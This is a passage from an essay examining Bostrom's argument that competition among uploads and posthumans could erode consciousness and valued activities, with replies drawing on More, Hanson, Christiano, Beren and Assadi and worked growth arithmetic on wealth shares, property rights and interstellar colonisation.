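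The two processes can also run at the same time. Suppose there are a hundred uploads, all of whom respect property. Fifty spend half their income on music and the rest on copying themselves, and their number doubles every two years. The other fifty care only about work, spend everything on copies and double every year. After ten years there are 1,600 music lovers and 51,200 of the others. The market has worked as Hayek described throughout. Each upload got what it paid for, and instrument makers correctly learned from prices that music had become a minor trade. No one has lost anything yet, and there are more music lovers than at the start. But they have fallen from half the population to 3 percent, and the market now responds mainly to minds that have no use for music.

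This is easy to miss in today's economy because competition mostly selects firms and products. When a restaurant fails, the cook finds another job. More makes a similar point about memes, Richard Dawkins's term for ideas and habits that spread by copying. He says that when a meme dies, the person who held it survives, with unfortunate exceptions such as kamikaze pilots and the followers of the cult leader Jim Jones. People can benefit from ruthless competition among restaurants or ideas because they usually survive when these fail. An upload that has to earn the rent on its own hardware is itself a competitor, and may stop running if it fails.

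More unintentionally showed the difficulty in July 1996, when he answered Ben Goertzel's objections. He wrote that free markets needn't choose the best result, only a better one than any other known system would. He added that he saw no way to tell what a good result was except through "the free choices of individuals contracting with one another". That is a sensible test for a fixed group of people, but if the group changes, the test changes too. Half of the hundred uploads at the start would say that a world without music was not a good result, but ten years later 97 percent of their successors wouldn't mind it.

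Another member, Peter McCluskey, came closer to the problem that August, in the argument over whether governments were spontaneous orders. He asked what ordering rules governed the evolution of wings, and said he expected no clear or simple ones beyond the principle that "entities which expand/reproduce tend to dominate a system". He also suggested that the FDA might be a spontaneous order, produced by congressmen reacting to headlines about bad drugs. McCluskey was arguing about definitions and drew no pessimistic conclusion, but his principle does not guarantee that what comes to dominate will be worth having.

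In the 1991 essay, More expected people to have fewer children as they grew richer, following the trend in developed countries, and he wanted parents to bear the full social cost of the children they made. Among uploads, this would restrain only those who couldn't afford copies, so the ability to pay would decide who multiplied. He also expected people to gain increasing control over their own bodies, thoughts and feelings. Each music lover in the example has complete control of that kind and never changes, but the music lovers' share still shrinks.

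The essay makes two concessions that a critic could build on. One is that constructed orders have their place, as More repeated on the list in 1996. He thinks they belong within a society, while society as a whole should order itself. But one of his examples, an artificial ecosystem, doesn't quite fit this view. People set it up to evolve new forms of life, without knowing what will appear but expecting some of it to be useful. Its creators stand outside it and can keep the useful organisms and discard the rest. Competing posthumans would be inside the ecosystem, and nobody would be selecting among them unless they arranged to do so themselves.

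More made the other concession in a note explaining the word "contelligence", which he used for consciousness and intelligence combined because the two may not always go together. By intelligence he meant the ability to perform a range of tasks, and by consciousness he meant awareness, especially of oneself. He wrote that people considering uploading would want to be sure of remaining conscious as well as becoming extremely intelligent. He left this for customers to judge, and customers are usually good at noticing when a product has failed them. But if an upload could lose consciousness and keep all its abilities, it would go on working and recommending the procedure, and other customers could not tell from its behaviour that anything had gone wrong.

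## How could competition among posthumans destroy what has value?

Max More left customers to judge whether an upload would still be conscious. Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if minds without consciousness were cheaper to run. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes one society full of intelligent activity that nobody experiences, and another whose members are conscious but only work. Both societies develop out of ordinary competition among posthumans, without war or any intent to destroy.

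Bostrom circulated a draft of the paper in May 2001. Before publishing it, he outlined the argument in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), a survey of threats that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Many of these threats are sudden, like a nuclear war or an engineered virus. He called the slow ones "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny part of what it could have had. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25 percent, but he gave no separate figure for whimpers.

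### The claim and its premises

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. People who hold this view think the past evolution of biology, ideas and technology is a good reason to expect evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable. Bostrom doesn't name anyone who holds it, though More comes close when he talks of carrying nature's evolution to new peaks.

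He instead recommends agnosticism, because he thinks we have no strong reason for or against assuming that posthuman evolution would go wrong by default. To refute him, a critic therefore has to give a positive reason to expect a good outcome. Objecting that the bad outcomes are speculative isn't enough, because the good ones are speculative too. But agnosticism doesn't settle how much freedom would be worth giving up to guard against the bad outcomes.

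In 2002 Bostrom set out the argument in eleven links, which he described as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof. Combined with the longer paper, they come down to seven premises:

1. Evolution has produced conscious beings who enjoy their lives, but this doesn't show that it will go on doing so.
2. Uploads and other software minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them could work far faster than it does among humans.
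3. Unless something limits copying, their numbers will grow faster than the economy, and average income will fall close to what it costs to keep a mind running.
4. Minds that spend resources on things that don't help them multiply or gain more resources will lose ground to minds that don't.
5. Consciousness, and activities such as play and friendship, may turn out to be spending of this kind.
6. If they are, the minds that have given them up will end up with nearly everything, or with everything.
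7. A world like that would have lost most or all of what makes it worth having.

Bostrom concludes that we shouldn't be confident about leaving posthuman evolution to itself. He adds that if the default course is bad, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could change it. In the 2004 paper he calls beings that keep their consciousness and the activities they value for their own sake "eudaemonic agents", which he had called "hobbyists" in 2002. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, which give up everything that doesn't help them multiply or gain resources.

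Minds that use resources on things that don't help them compete will almost certainly lose ground. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, which restates both of Bostrom's scenarios, illustrates this with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for making copies, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to make protein coats or do anything else except replicate, and those that replicated fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

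Spiegelman's RNA was supplied with raw materials, but competing uploads would have to earn theirs, so they would need to keep a great many abilities. Bostrom sets aside futures in which minds become simpler. He worries that minds could become more complex and more intelligent and still lose the parts we care about.

### Minds that rent their own functions

The first scenario begins with people who upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its arithmetic or language skills, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread.

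An upload can now save money by renting mental faculties instead of running its own. Suppose its language faculty takes up a tenth of its computing bill, but it talks for only an hour a day. A rented module that serves twenty clients in turn would cost it much less. It also rents arithmetic, and eventually an "executive-module" that scans its goals and manages its assets to fulfil them. Bostrom compares uploads that would rather keep doing these things for themselves to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. Such uploads are less efficient, so they lose out over time.

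The end result is a list of goals, some money and a network of modules under contract to one another. Perhaps nothing in this network is conscious. Every purchase saved money, and consciousness could have disappeared without any single purchase ending anyone's experience.

Bostrom supports this with present-day comparisons. We don't usually think that a company feels anything beyond what its employees feel, and we close companies that benefit nobody without worrying about the company's own welfare. We also don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a small part of the brain that causes epileptic fits, if the rest then works better. So a society made up of large networks and small modules could be much cleverer and richer than ours and still contain no one whose welfare matters. For Bostrom, the catastrophe would be that none of these machines was conscious. He thinks it makes no fundamental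 moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

### Conscious workers with nothing else to do

In Bostrom's second scenario, competition could eliminate activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, dancing, philosophy, food, friendship and parenting. This scenario doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Enjoying these activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he suggests that in the future the greatest rewards may go to "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. Minds that spent time on leisure would then lose ground.

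The workers in this scenario might not be miserable. An upload that hates its job is probably less productive than one that likes it, so competition could favour copies that enjoy working on the eighth decimal place. Bostrom doesn't discuss this possibility, but he would still have reason to call their world impoverished, because it would contain one pleasure instead of the many he lists.

### Why the past is a poor guide

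Bostrom argues that evolution's path on Earth from simple replicators to people is not good evidence that evolution tends to produce things of value, because we could not have observed anything else. Suppose that life goes on to produce intelligent observers on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it starts. All of those observers will find that evolution on their planet went well. If life gets this far on only one planet in 1,000, the observers there will find the same thing, and the other 999 planets will have no observers. Our evolutionary record would look the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which case is ours.

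In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom admitted that reasoning about such effects was methodologically very complex. The effect also covers only what had to happen before anyone could ask the question. People did not need antibiotics or rising wages to wonder about evolution, so the improvements of the last few centuries still count as evidence.

But even a reliable trend can stop being good for those it has produced. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of small fish that give rise to bigger fish, which then eat them. A middle-sized fish may be glad this happened, since otherwise it wouldn't exist, but it would be making a mistake if it helped to create even bigger fish. Carlsmith adds that only a few political and economic systems have competed with each other, and only for a short time, so we have not yet seen what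 unrestrained competition would eventually favour.

Bostrom also has an explanation of why modern life is comfortable, but it gives little reassurance about the future. He argues that human wishes are out of evolutionary equilibrium because they suited conditions that have since changed. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, men would donate all the sperm they could and women would donate eggs. Most people do neither, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

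If technology and society somehow stayed as they are, he expects that people would eventually evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might raise birth rates sooner. The Hutterites, a religious sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study. If all nine survive and stay in the sect, its numbers more than quadruple each generation.

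For now, human biology also slows population growth, because a woman can have only about one child a year and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. Uploads would face neither delay, and Bostrom thinks their population could double in days or less.

Average income has risen over the last two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. If uploads could be copied without limit, the population would grow faster than the economy, and income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to exist. Bostrom cites Robin Hanson's 1994 article on the economics of uploads for this conclusion. A guaranteed minimum income would soon bankrupt whoever paid it. Settling other planets would not help for long either. Even if a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, while unrestricted copying would increase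 its population exponentially.

Parts of the argument would hold without this fall in income, since one type can outcompete another while both are rich. But poverty would make the process faster and harsher, because an upload that earns just enough to keep running can't afford time off.

### Would posthumans still show off?

People were dancing and joking long before the modern economy, so Bostrom can't explain these habits as a result of our recent good fortune. Many biologists explain such behaviour as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Likewise, a person who spends years learning the violin shows that they have energy and resources to spare. If posthumans also need to prove their qualities to one another, they may have a competitive reason to keep making music.

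Bostrom concedes that this is hard to rule out, but he gives three reasons for doubting it. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Second, posthumans may have more efficient ways to prove what they are like. A bank deciding on a loan already looks more closely at your accounts than at your watch, and an auditing firm could inspect an upload's mind directly. Third, a signal that consumes a lot of resources need not be worth having for its own sake, and Bostrom writes that future displays might resemble the toad's croak more than the nightingale's song. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying vast amounts of their own wealth.

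Bostrom's point about mates is the weakest because, as he says, displays also advertise social status and the quality of one's allies, which would matter to uploads too. His point about auditing is stronger, since software is easier to inspect than a brain. But an upload that lets an auditor read its mind also gives the auditor a chance to steal a copy. Uploads that feared this might keep using displays, some of which might be beautiful. This possibility gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't justify the confidence Bostrom is criticising.

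### Losing ground while getting richer

Take two types of posthuman that both earn 5 percent on their wealth in every period. The first type reinvests everything. The second spends a fifth of its income on leisure, so its wealth grows at 4 percent. At the start, the leisured type owns 99 percent of all wealth, which is 99 times as much as its rivals own. In each period this ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.04/1.05. The two types are level after *n* periods, where

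99 × (1.04/1.05)^*n* = 1,

which gives an *n* of about 480. After another 480 periods the leisured type owns only about 1 percent.

If a period is a year, the leisured type takes nearly five centuries to fall to half. If the economy of uploads runs so fast that a period is a week, it takes a little over nine years. Cutting back on leisure only delays the result. A type that spent a fiftieth of its income on leisure would still draw level with its rivals after about 4,800 periods.

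Yet the leisured type never becomes poorer. By the time the two are level, it is about 150 million times as rich as at the start and spends 150 million times as much on leisure.

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one type can be outcompeted. In the relative sense, its share of all resources keeps falling, as in this example. In the absolute sense, its own resources shrink until it dies out. The difference in growth rates is enough to cause the relative decline, but extinction requires something more, such as the fitness-maximizers taking their neighbours' property. Bostrom thought it questionable whether eudaemonic agents could prevent that for ever.

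In 2002 he wrote that a relative decline might or might not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. In 2004 he called it a disaster in itself, because fitness-maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

How much they would use up depends on how long growth can continue. If the economy in the example could grow only about 2,700-fold before it ran out of resources, the leisured type would still own 94 percent. But the Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If wealth rose in proportion to power use, and the economy grew until it used all of the Sun's output, the leisured type's share would fall to about 9 percent. Its members might have wonderful lives, but most of the sunlight would go to minds with no use for leisure. Whether this is a disaster or merely a missed opportunity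 depends partly on whether those minds have lives worth living.

The example also assumes that leisure never raises income enough to cover its cost. If time off made the leisured type inventive enough to earn 6.25 percent instead of 5, it would have 5 percent left after spending a fifth of its income, and it would keep pace with its rivals indefinitely.

### Does consciousness cost anything?

The first scenario requires the most efficient minds to be unconscious. They would not be if consciousness did something essential that no unconscious process could do. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, use pain as an example. If feeling pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where you were hurt, a creature that felt nothing might still pull its hand away from a hot stove, but it wouldn't learn to avoid the stove. Posthumans that needed this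 kind of learning would then have to remain able to feel pain.

Consciousness might instead do useful work that another mechanism could do with fewer resources. Evolution had to build minds out of neurons, and feeling may have been the best solution with those materials. An upload that could redesign itself would have other options. In that case, consciousness would waste resources, as Bostrom fears.

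Or consciousness might have no effects, and merely accompany certain kinds of processing. Natural selection acts only on outward effects, as Fitch and colleagues point out, so it could neither weed out such consciousness nor preserve it. If experience accompanies only brain-like processing, it would disappear when uploads changed to a different design for reasons unrelated to consciousness. It would be safe only if it accompanied every design good enough to compete.

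Researchers have not settled which of these is right. Fitch and colleagues, introducing a collection by 28 scholars on why consciousness evolved, say that philosophers and neuroscientists have mostly avoided the question. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) reports that leading researchers have not agreed on a theory of what consciousness does or why it evolved. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) assumes, as a working hypothesis, that consciousness has an important function, but notes that some researchers regard it as a by-product of complex brains.

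*What is consciousness and what it is for* (2025) lists several proposals, one of which links consciousness to complex tasks that are new or require flexibility. Competing posthumans would constantly face new problems. If solving them required consciousness, some minds in the economy would stay conscious, although those doing routine work might not.

Humphrey's *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) supports both sides. He argues that felt experience arose late, long after many animals had developed a shared mental "workspace" for handling information. He uses blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they can't see, as a model of how most animals perceive. If he is right, much competent behaviour has never involved any feeling. But he also thinks a conscious self brings an animal crucial psychological benefits. LeDoux (2025),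 in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, distinguishes three kinds of human consciousness, each of which may have evolved differently and for different reasons. Posthumans might therefore keep one kind and lose another.

Even if researchers agreed on a function for consciousness, that alone would not refute Bostrom. It would show only that consciousness helped animals with the brains they had, and other kinds of mind might not need it. Fitch and colleagues argue against the philosopher's "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Such a being is impossible if consciousness has a function that nothing else can perform. But the modules in Bostrom's scenario only have to do paid work, which doesn't require behaving exactly like a person. A module that could never learn to fear a stove might still do accounting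 very well.

High intelligence may not guarantee consciousness either. Carlsmith thinks the winners of an unrestrained competition might not be conscious, even though he expects them to have a sophisticated understanding of the universe and extremely advanced technology, both of which they would need to win.

### Are human-like minds inefficient?

Bostrom admits that splitting minds into modules might not be efficient. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module built to fit it, and both may have to fit the module that makes decisions. If so, the most efficient unit could be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, and rented modules would never become common.

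He refers readers to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy every service separately on the market. Coase answered that using the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. The same applies to an upload. If sending a calculation to an outside module saves five cents, but explaining the problem and checking the answer costs six, the upload will do the calculation itself.

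But technology could easily change this balance. Minds that exchange information directly rather than in words might explain the problem for one cent instead of six. Bostrom suspects that human-type minds are efficient only within the limits of human neurology, and that those limits would no longer apply once modules could be copied at will. Even if very small modules proved impractical, the most efficient mind might be much larger than ours, or similar in size but organised completely differently.

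Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, gives a reason to expect larger minds. Empires stop growing partly because rulers can't trust their generals and tax collectors. A software mind could use exact copies of itself in these roles and stay in constant contact with them, which would remove much of this problem. Beren compares the result to the change from single cells to animals. A bacterium has to do nearly everything for itself, while a liver cell can specialise. If minds joined together in the same way, their parts could specialise too, and there would be less need for an all-round mind like a human's.

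### Competition as the source of human values

Although he expects this specialisation, Beren rejects the view that harsh competition must destroy everything we value. He points out that our ancestors evolved under it. Affection and friendship helped animals that looked after one another in hard times. Play and curiosity led them to explore. Anger, and even envy, gave them a motive to deal with cheats and would-be tyrants. He also doubts that freedom from competition would help our values much, because creatures under little pressure tend to drift in directions nobody would particularly want.

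Competition does not always produce a single winning type. Many kinds of plankton live in much the same water, even though they compete fiercely. An organism that puts more energy into one ability has less for the others, and rivals can gain by specialising in beating a very common type. A world of competing posthumans might therefore stay varied, but that variety need not include anything of value. Plankton presumably have no values, and many kinds of unconscious module would be no better for anyone than one kind.

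Bostrom had already accepted part of Beren's case. In 2002 he wrote that play presumably evolved because it was adaptive, and that the danger was that nothing guaranteed it would remain so. They disagree mainly about how closely the future will resemble the conditions in which our values arose. Beren lists several of those conditions: the agents have roughly equal power, gain by cooperating, can communicate, remember how others have treated them, have to guard against cheats, and lack the computing power to work out the best action in every case.

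Uploads would probably meet some of these conditions better than we do, because they could keep perfect records of who had broken an agreement and communicate much faster. But Beren notes that other conditions might fail. If minds could read one another directly, cheating might become impossible, and the feelings that help people police it would no longer be useful. If two minds could merge, they might do that instead of becoming friends.

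Computing power could matter most. Beren regards rules such as "do not steal" as rough summaries of when cooperation benefits the person cooperating. People follow them because they can't calculate the consequences of each theft. A mind that could calculate those consequences would not need the rule. It might never steal, because it found that stealing was never in its interest, and still care nothing about the people it could have robbed.

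## Would markets and property rights protect lives worth living?

Suppose an upload likes to spend every tenth hour playing the piano. It earns enough to pay for its own computing and accepts the lost income. A libertarian can reasonably ask why this is anyone else's business. People who value leisure, friendship and consciousness will pay for them, as they now pay for holidays. People who care only about growth will invest more and end up richer, but they take nothing from the pianist. Bostrom raises this objection himself, and notes that we see no need today to tax investment just to encourage people to consume.

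The objection is strong. In the earlier example, the leisured type grew at 4 percent while its rivals grew at 5, and it lost nearly all of its 99 percent share. But it grew richer throughout, and it chose leisure knowing that it would grow more slowly. An extropian could say that any policy to protect its share would make some people pay for other people's hobbies.

Bostrom still doubts the market would be enough. Owners may lose their property, their preferences may change over generations, and everyone may want good lives to survive without anyone paying to protect them.

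### Theft, law and alliances

Fitness-maximizers could take property in a coup, through many small thefts, or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they took, because they would be less productive.

Biased law is probably the most serious of these dangers, since it needs no violence and wealth usually buys influence. If a government charged every running mind the same annual fee, a network of rented modules might not count as a mind and so pay nothing, while the pianist went bankrupt.

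Rich fitness-maximizers would also want secure property, because they would have to deal with one another. Once the leisured type owned only 1 percent of everything, seizing its property would make its rivals only about 1 percent richer and might alarm every other owner. This deterrent is weaker if the victims are easy to tell apart from other owners. Settlers, for example, have often respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who were there before them.

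Interstellar conquest may be unprofitable. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) assumes that it is, because defenders could destroy the resources they had claimed before an invader seized them, leaving the invader with a loss. But this threat deters only invaders who want the resources, and it does little to protect an upload that rents its hardware from someone who can switch it off.

Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents might survive even if war did break out, although an ecologist would expect the less efficient of two types competing for the same niche to die out. Posthumans can form alliances, and the eudaemonic agents need not all be on the same side. Coalitions would bid for the support of unaffiliated agents, and some eudaemonic agents would strike a good bargain with the eventual winner. If mind-scanning and control over motives let everyone commit permanently to an alliance, the victors could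 not turn on their weaker partners.

These agents would have to make their bargain early, while the coalitions still needed them. They would also need to be sure the commitment was genuine, which may be difficult even when both sides can read the code. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, gives an example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

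Bostrom's argument also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, and he admits that the war would waste lives and resources. The alliance that emerged would in effect be a singleton, so any eudaemonic agents who survived this way would owe their safety to a central power rather than the market.

### Would owners go on wanting the same things?

A market supplies good lives only as long as someone wants to pay for them. Bostrom says eudaemonic preferences will last only if those who hold them live forever without changing their minds, or pass them on undiluted to nearly all their descendants. If some of them lose interest in leisure, at least as many fitness-maximizers must become interested in it.

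The number of defectors hardly matters. If the leisured type owned everything, and the owners of one millionth of its wealth then gave up leisure and grew at 5 percent instead of 4, they would catch up with the rest after about 1,440 periods. That is only three times as long as if they had started with 1 percent. *Transcend Or Die*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies the same arithmetic to a species that tries to give up expansion. If 1 percent of the expansionists keep expanding, 6.64 doublings are enough to restore their old numbers.

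Bostrom suggests that people could make "safety pacts" before altering themselves. You might give a trusted friend, or a copy of yourself, the power to reverse the change if it turned you into someone you would not have wanted to be. Such pacts could prevent many accidents, but they are voluntary, and the people who most want to become fitness-maximizers have the least reason to make them.

### Who would pay for a good far future?

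Many people would like happy, conscious beings to exist long after their own time. Economists call the existence of such beings a public good, because one person's satisfaction from it leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude those who didn't contribute.

Suppose a million people each value the survival of eudaemonic beings at 100 dollars, and a fund that could guarantee it costs a million dollars. The fund is worth a hundred times its price. But if you give one dollar, you pay for a millionth of the result, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to you. So you keep your dollar, everyone else does the same, and the eudaemonic beings die out, even though everyone would have preferred that they all pay.

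Bostrom's argument fits mortals better than uploads. If I die in forty years, I can only wish for other people to have good lives in the year 3000. An upload that expects to be alive then can pay for its own good life, and it gets the full benefit of what it spends. The argument therefore applies mainly to people's concern for others, including minds that don't yet exist.

People also sometimes provide public goods without a state. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divide the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one place every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the agreement themselves, which was practical because they could see one another's boats. Colonists a thousand light years apart, however, would learn of a broken agreement a thousand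 years late.

### The race for unclaimed stars

Max More wanted even the oceans and the air to have private owners, but it is hard to see how anyone could own a star that nobody has reached. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what might happen if unreached stars had no owners. Hanson announced the paper on the extropians' list that March, and he thanked Bostrom, Finney, Leitl, Metzger and Sandberg, among others, for their comments. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but Bostrom used the model to argue that even perfectly secure property rights would not prevent a vast loss beyond the territory they covered.

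In the model, a probe called a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star. It uses local resources to grow into a colony, then launches more seeds towards stars further out. Some seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Hanson assumed that the first seed to reach an oasis gets it, because he could not see how anyone would enforce an earlier claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that technology had stopped improving, that colonists differed in their values and were free to act on them, and that colonization continued for a very long time.

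Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. The average number of surviving seeds is then

*G* = *N*/*A*.

*G* ends up at 1 at the very front of the wave, where every oasis is still free. Suppose colonies there had two surviving seeds each. Some could launch a little earlier, or aim a little further, and still replace themselves despite losing more seeds. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until colonies at the front have only one surviving seed each and can't go faster without failing to replace themselves.

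The model also implies extreme spending on durability. If the risk per light year is constant and a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of arriving, a seed twice as good at surviving collisions has one chance in a million. The sturdier seed would be worth up to a million times as much.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gave a version without equations. Colonists at the front spend little on luxuries and don't care what state they leave a star in. Those who fall behind look for a way back to the front, even an unlikely one. Hanson thought the colonists could still find value and happiness in such lives. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

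Hanson compared the colonists' race to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. He similarly expected colonists to ignore anything too slow to exploit, including most starlight. He never estimated what fraction of all resources the race would consume.

There are reasons to think it might be small. Sandberg had earlier helped to show that a civilisation could send probes to every reachable galaxy using a small part of one solar system. Such long journeys would allow few generations of colonies, so selection would have less opportunity to act than in Hanson's model. Going faster also takes much more energy near the speed of light. Even with perfect conversion of mass into energy, accelerating a probe to 98 percent of light speed takes about four times the energy contained in its mass, and reaching 99.5 percent takes about nine times. At some point dust limits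 the probe's speed, and using more energy to go faster is useless.

Wei Dai, a member of the list, asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly quiet. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out. In 2008 he described a similar arrangement, in which cooperating colonists form long "threads" and compete with outsiders only at the surface.

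### What would property rights change?

Enforceable titles to distant stars would remove the reason to race for them. Suppose a star is worth 100 units, and each rival's chance of getting it equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals will spend 25 units each, wasting half the star's value. Ten will spend 9 each, wasting 90 percent. If one of them already held a secure title, it could travel at whatever speed used the fewest resources and keep nearly all the value.

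Someone would have to allocate property titles before the race began and enforce them afterwards. Hanson thought a central power could enforce them only for a while. As long as the region around Earth was growing and innovating quickly, it could send faster, better-equipped expeditions to overtake anyone who broke the rules. Once progress slowed, colonists with a good head start could never be caught.

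Even perfect enforcement of property rights would not stop ownership from changing. Fitness-maximizers growing at 5 percent could buy stars from anyone willing to sell, and a eudaemonic owner who lost interest in music could turn its star into a factory. Property rights would protect eudaemonic owners from robbery and prevent much waste, but they would not determine how most of the universe was used.

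### Working now and enjoying it later

Agents with good values could work and invest as hard as the fitness-maximizers during the race, and put off all consumption until it is over. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with first making this argument, in 2012. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it further in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He points out that if you want to fill the universe with happy people and your rival wants to fill it with copies of himself, you will start by gathering resources, as he does, rather than let him take everything. He concludes that selection favours patient agents, whatever they eventually do with their wealth.

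He explains why this has not been obvious in the past. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so those with an immediate urge to feed and breed did best. Humans can plan but cannot reliably pass on their values. A foundation meant to last for centuries has to keep hiring, and new staff gradually pull it back towards the opinions of people in general. Software minds might be free of both limitations.

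In the growth example, the leisured type could give up leisure and grow at 5 percent like everyone else, which would keep its share at 99 percent. After 480 periods it would be 99 times as rich as if it had spent a fifth of its income on leisure all along. But if it then resumed its old habits, its share would start to fall as before, so postponing leisure helps only if falling behind eventually stops mattering.

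Space may provide one. Because the universe is expanding, even a probe travelling at the speed of light could reach only galaxies within about 15 billion light years, by Sandberg's estimate. The race has to end when everything within reach is claimed. Hanson allows that many colonists could stop much sooner. Leaving a few settlers at each star would slow the leaders only slightly, so selection would act only weakly against the habit. He expected defence to take few resources, so those first settlers could hold the region indefinitely. They might be music lovers or fitness-maximizers, depending on whom the leaders happened to leave behind.

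The reply requires values to survive a very long period of self-denial. A person who works without a break for forty years may no longer enjoy anything else when she retires. A probe could carry an instruction, but somebody has to build competitive minds that keep to such instructions. A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that the ones humans could build in time would be efficient enough. Christiano admitted that he hadn't addressed how values might change during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that we would manage it above 50 percent but below 90.

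Property has to be secure throughout, and especially at the end, when patient investors finally stop investing but their rivals may not. Starting to enjoy their wealth too early could be disastrous. Sandberg found that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one can reach every target first by sending the same number of probes a little faster, so a slightly poorer group might get nothing.

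Finally, good values must not put their holder at a lasting disadvantage. Storing an instruction to create happy lives later should add almost nothing to a probe's mass. A small handicap would also take a long time to matter. If the leisured type's wealth grew at 4.99 percent per period and its rivals' at 5 percent, it would keep at least half of all wealth for about 48,000 periods, and the race might be over by then. But if consciousness itself slowed a mind down, the mind would have to switch it off until the race ended and rely on an unconscious successor to switch it back on.

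Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive but doubts that they would win. He notes in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) that corporations and states already plan strategically, and that a selfish person who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. If selection rewards only patience, it preserves the initial mix of patient altruists and patient selfish people.

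Much therefore depends on what patient people want today. Christiano thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly generous, though he says his impressions come largely from academics and intellectuals. He does not trust self-interest to produce a good world, because a merely self-interested society might spend nearly all its resources on machines that experience nothing. He expects most of the value to come from people who deliberately create it, even if they control only 1 percent of the resources. His argument defends patient altruists and gives little support to relying on markets alone. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, holds that too many factors are unknown for anyone to put a precise probability on a good future.

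### Who would enforce the titles?

Assadi asks more generally when people can choose their future. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, which supported larger populations. Those populations won the fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

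He identifies three things that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers. Property rights depend on the same things, because a title to a star is worth something only if a government enforces it, the neighbours agree to respect it, or the owner can defend it. The free-market reply therefore needs at least one of the three.

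Defence is the most attractive of these to a libertarian, since it would let each group ignore its competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean once had this kind of protection, because farmers couldn't cross the sea to reach them until ships improved.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

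If each factor is one half, the bound is 12.5 percent. To get it below 1 percent with three equal factors, you would have to be nearly 80 percent confident that each safeguard would work even if the ones before it had failed. The formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out first, which Assadi would account for by reducing the result in proportion.

The bound holds only if competition is certain to take over once all three safeguards are missing. The reinvestment argument is subject to this condition too, because patient agents also need a time when they can safely stop competing. Assadi treats their strategy as working only with a strong defensive advantage. An evolutionary future also need not be bad, since Assadi defines it by the absence of choice and leaves open how good or bad the lives in it would be.

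## Would natural selection still act on minds that design themselves?

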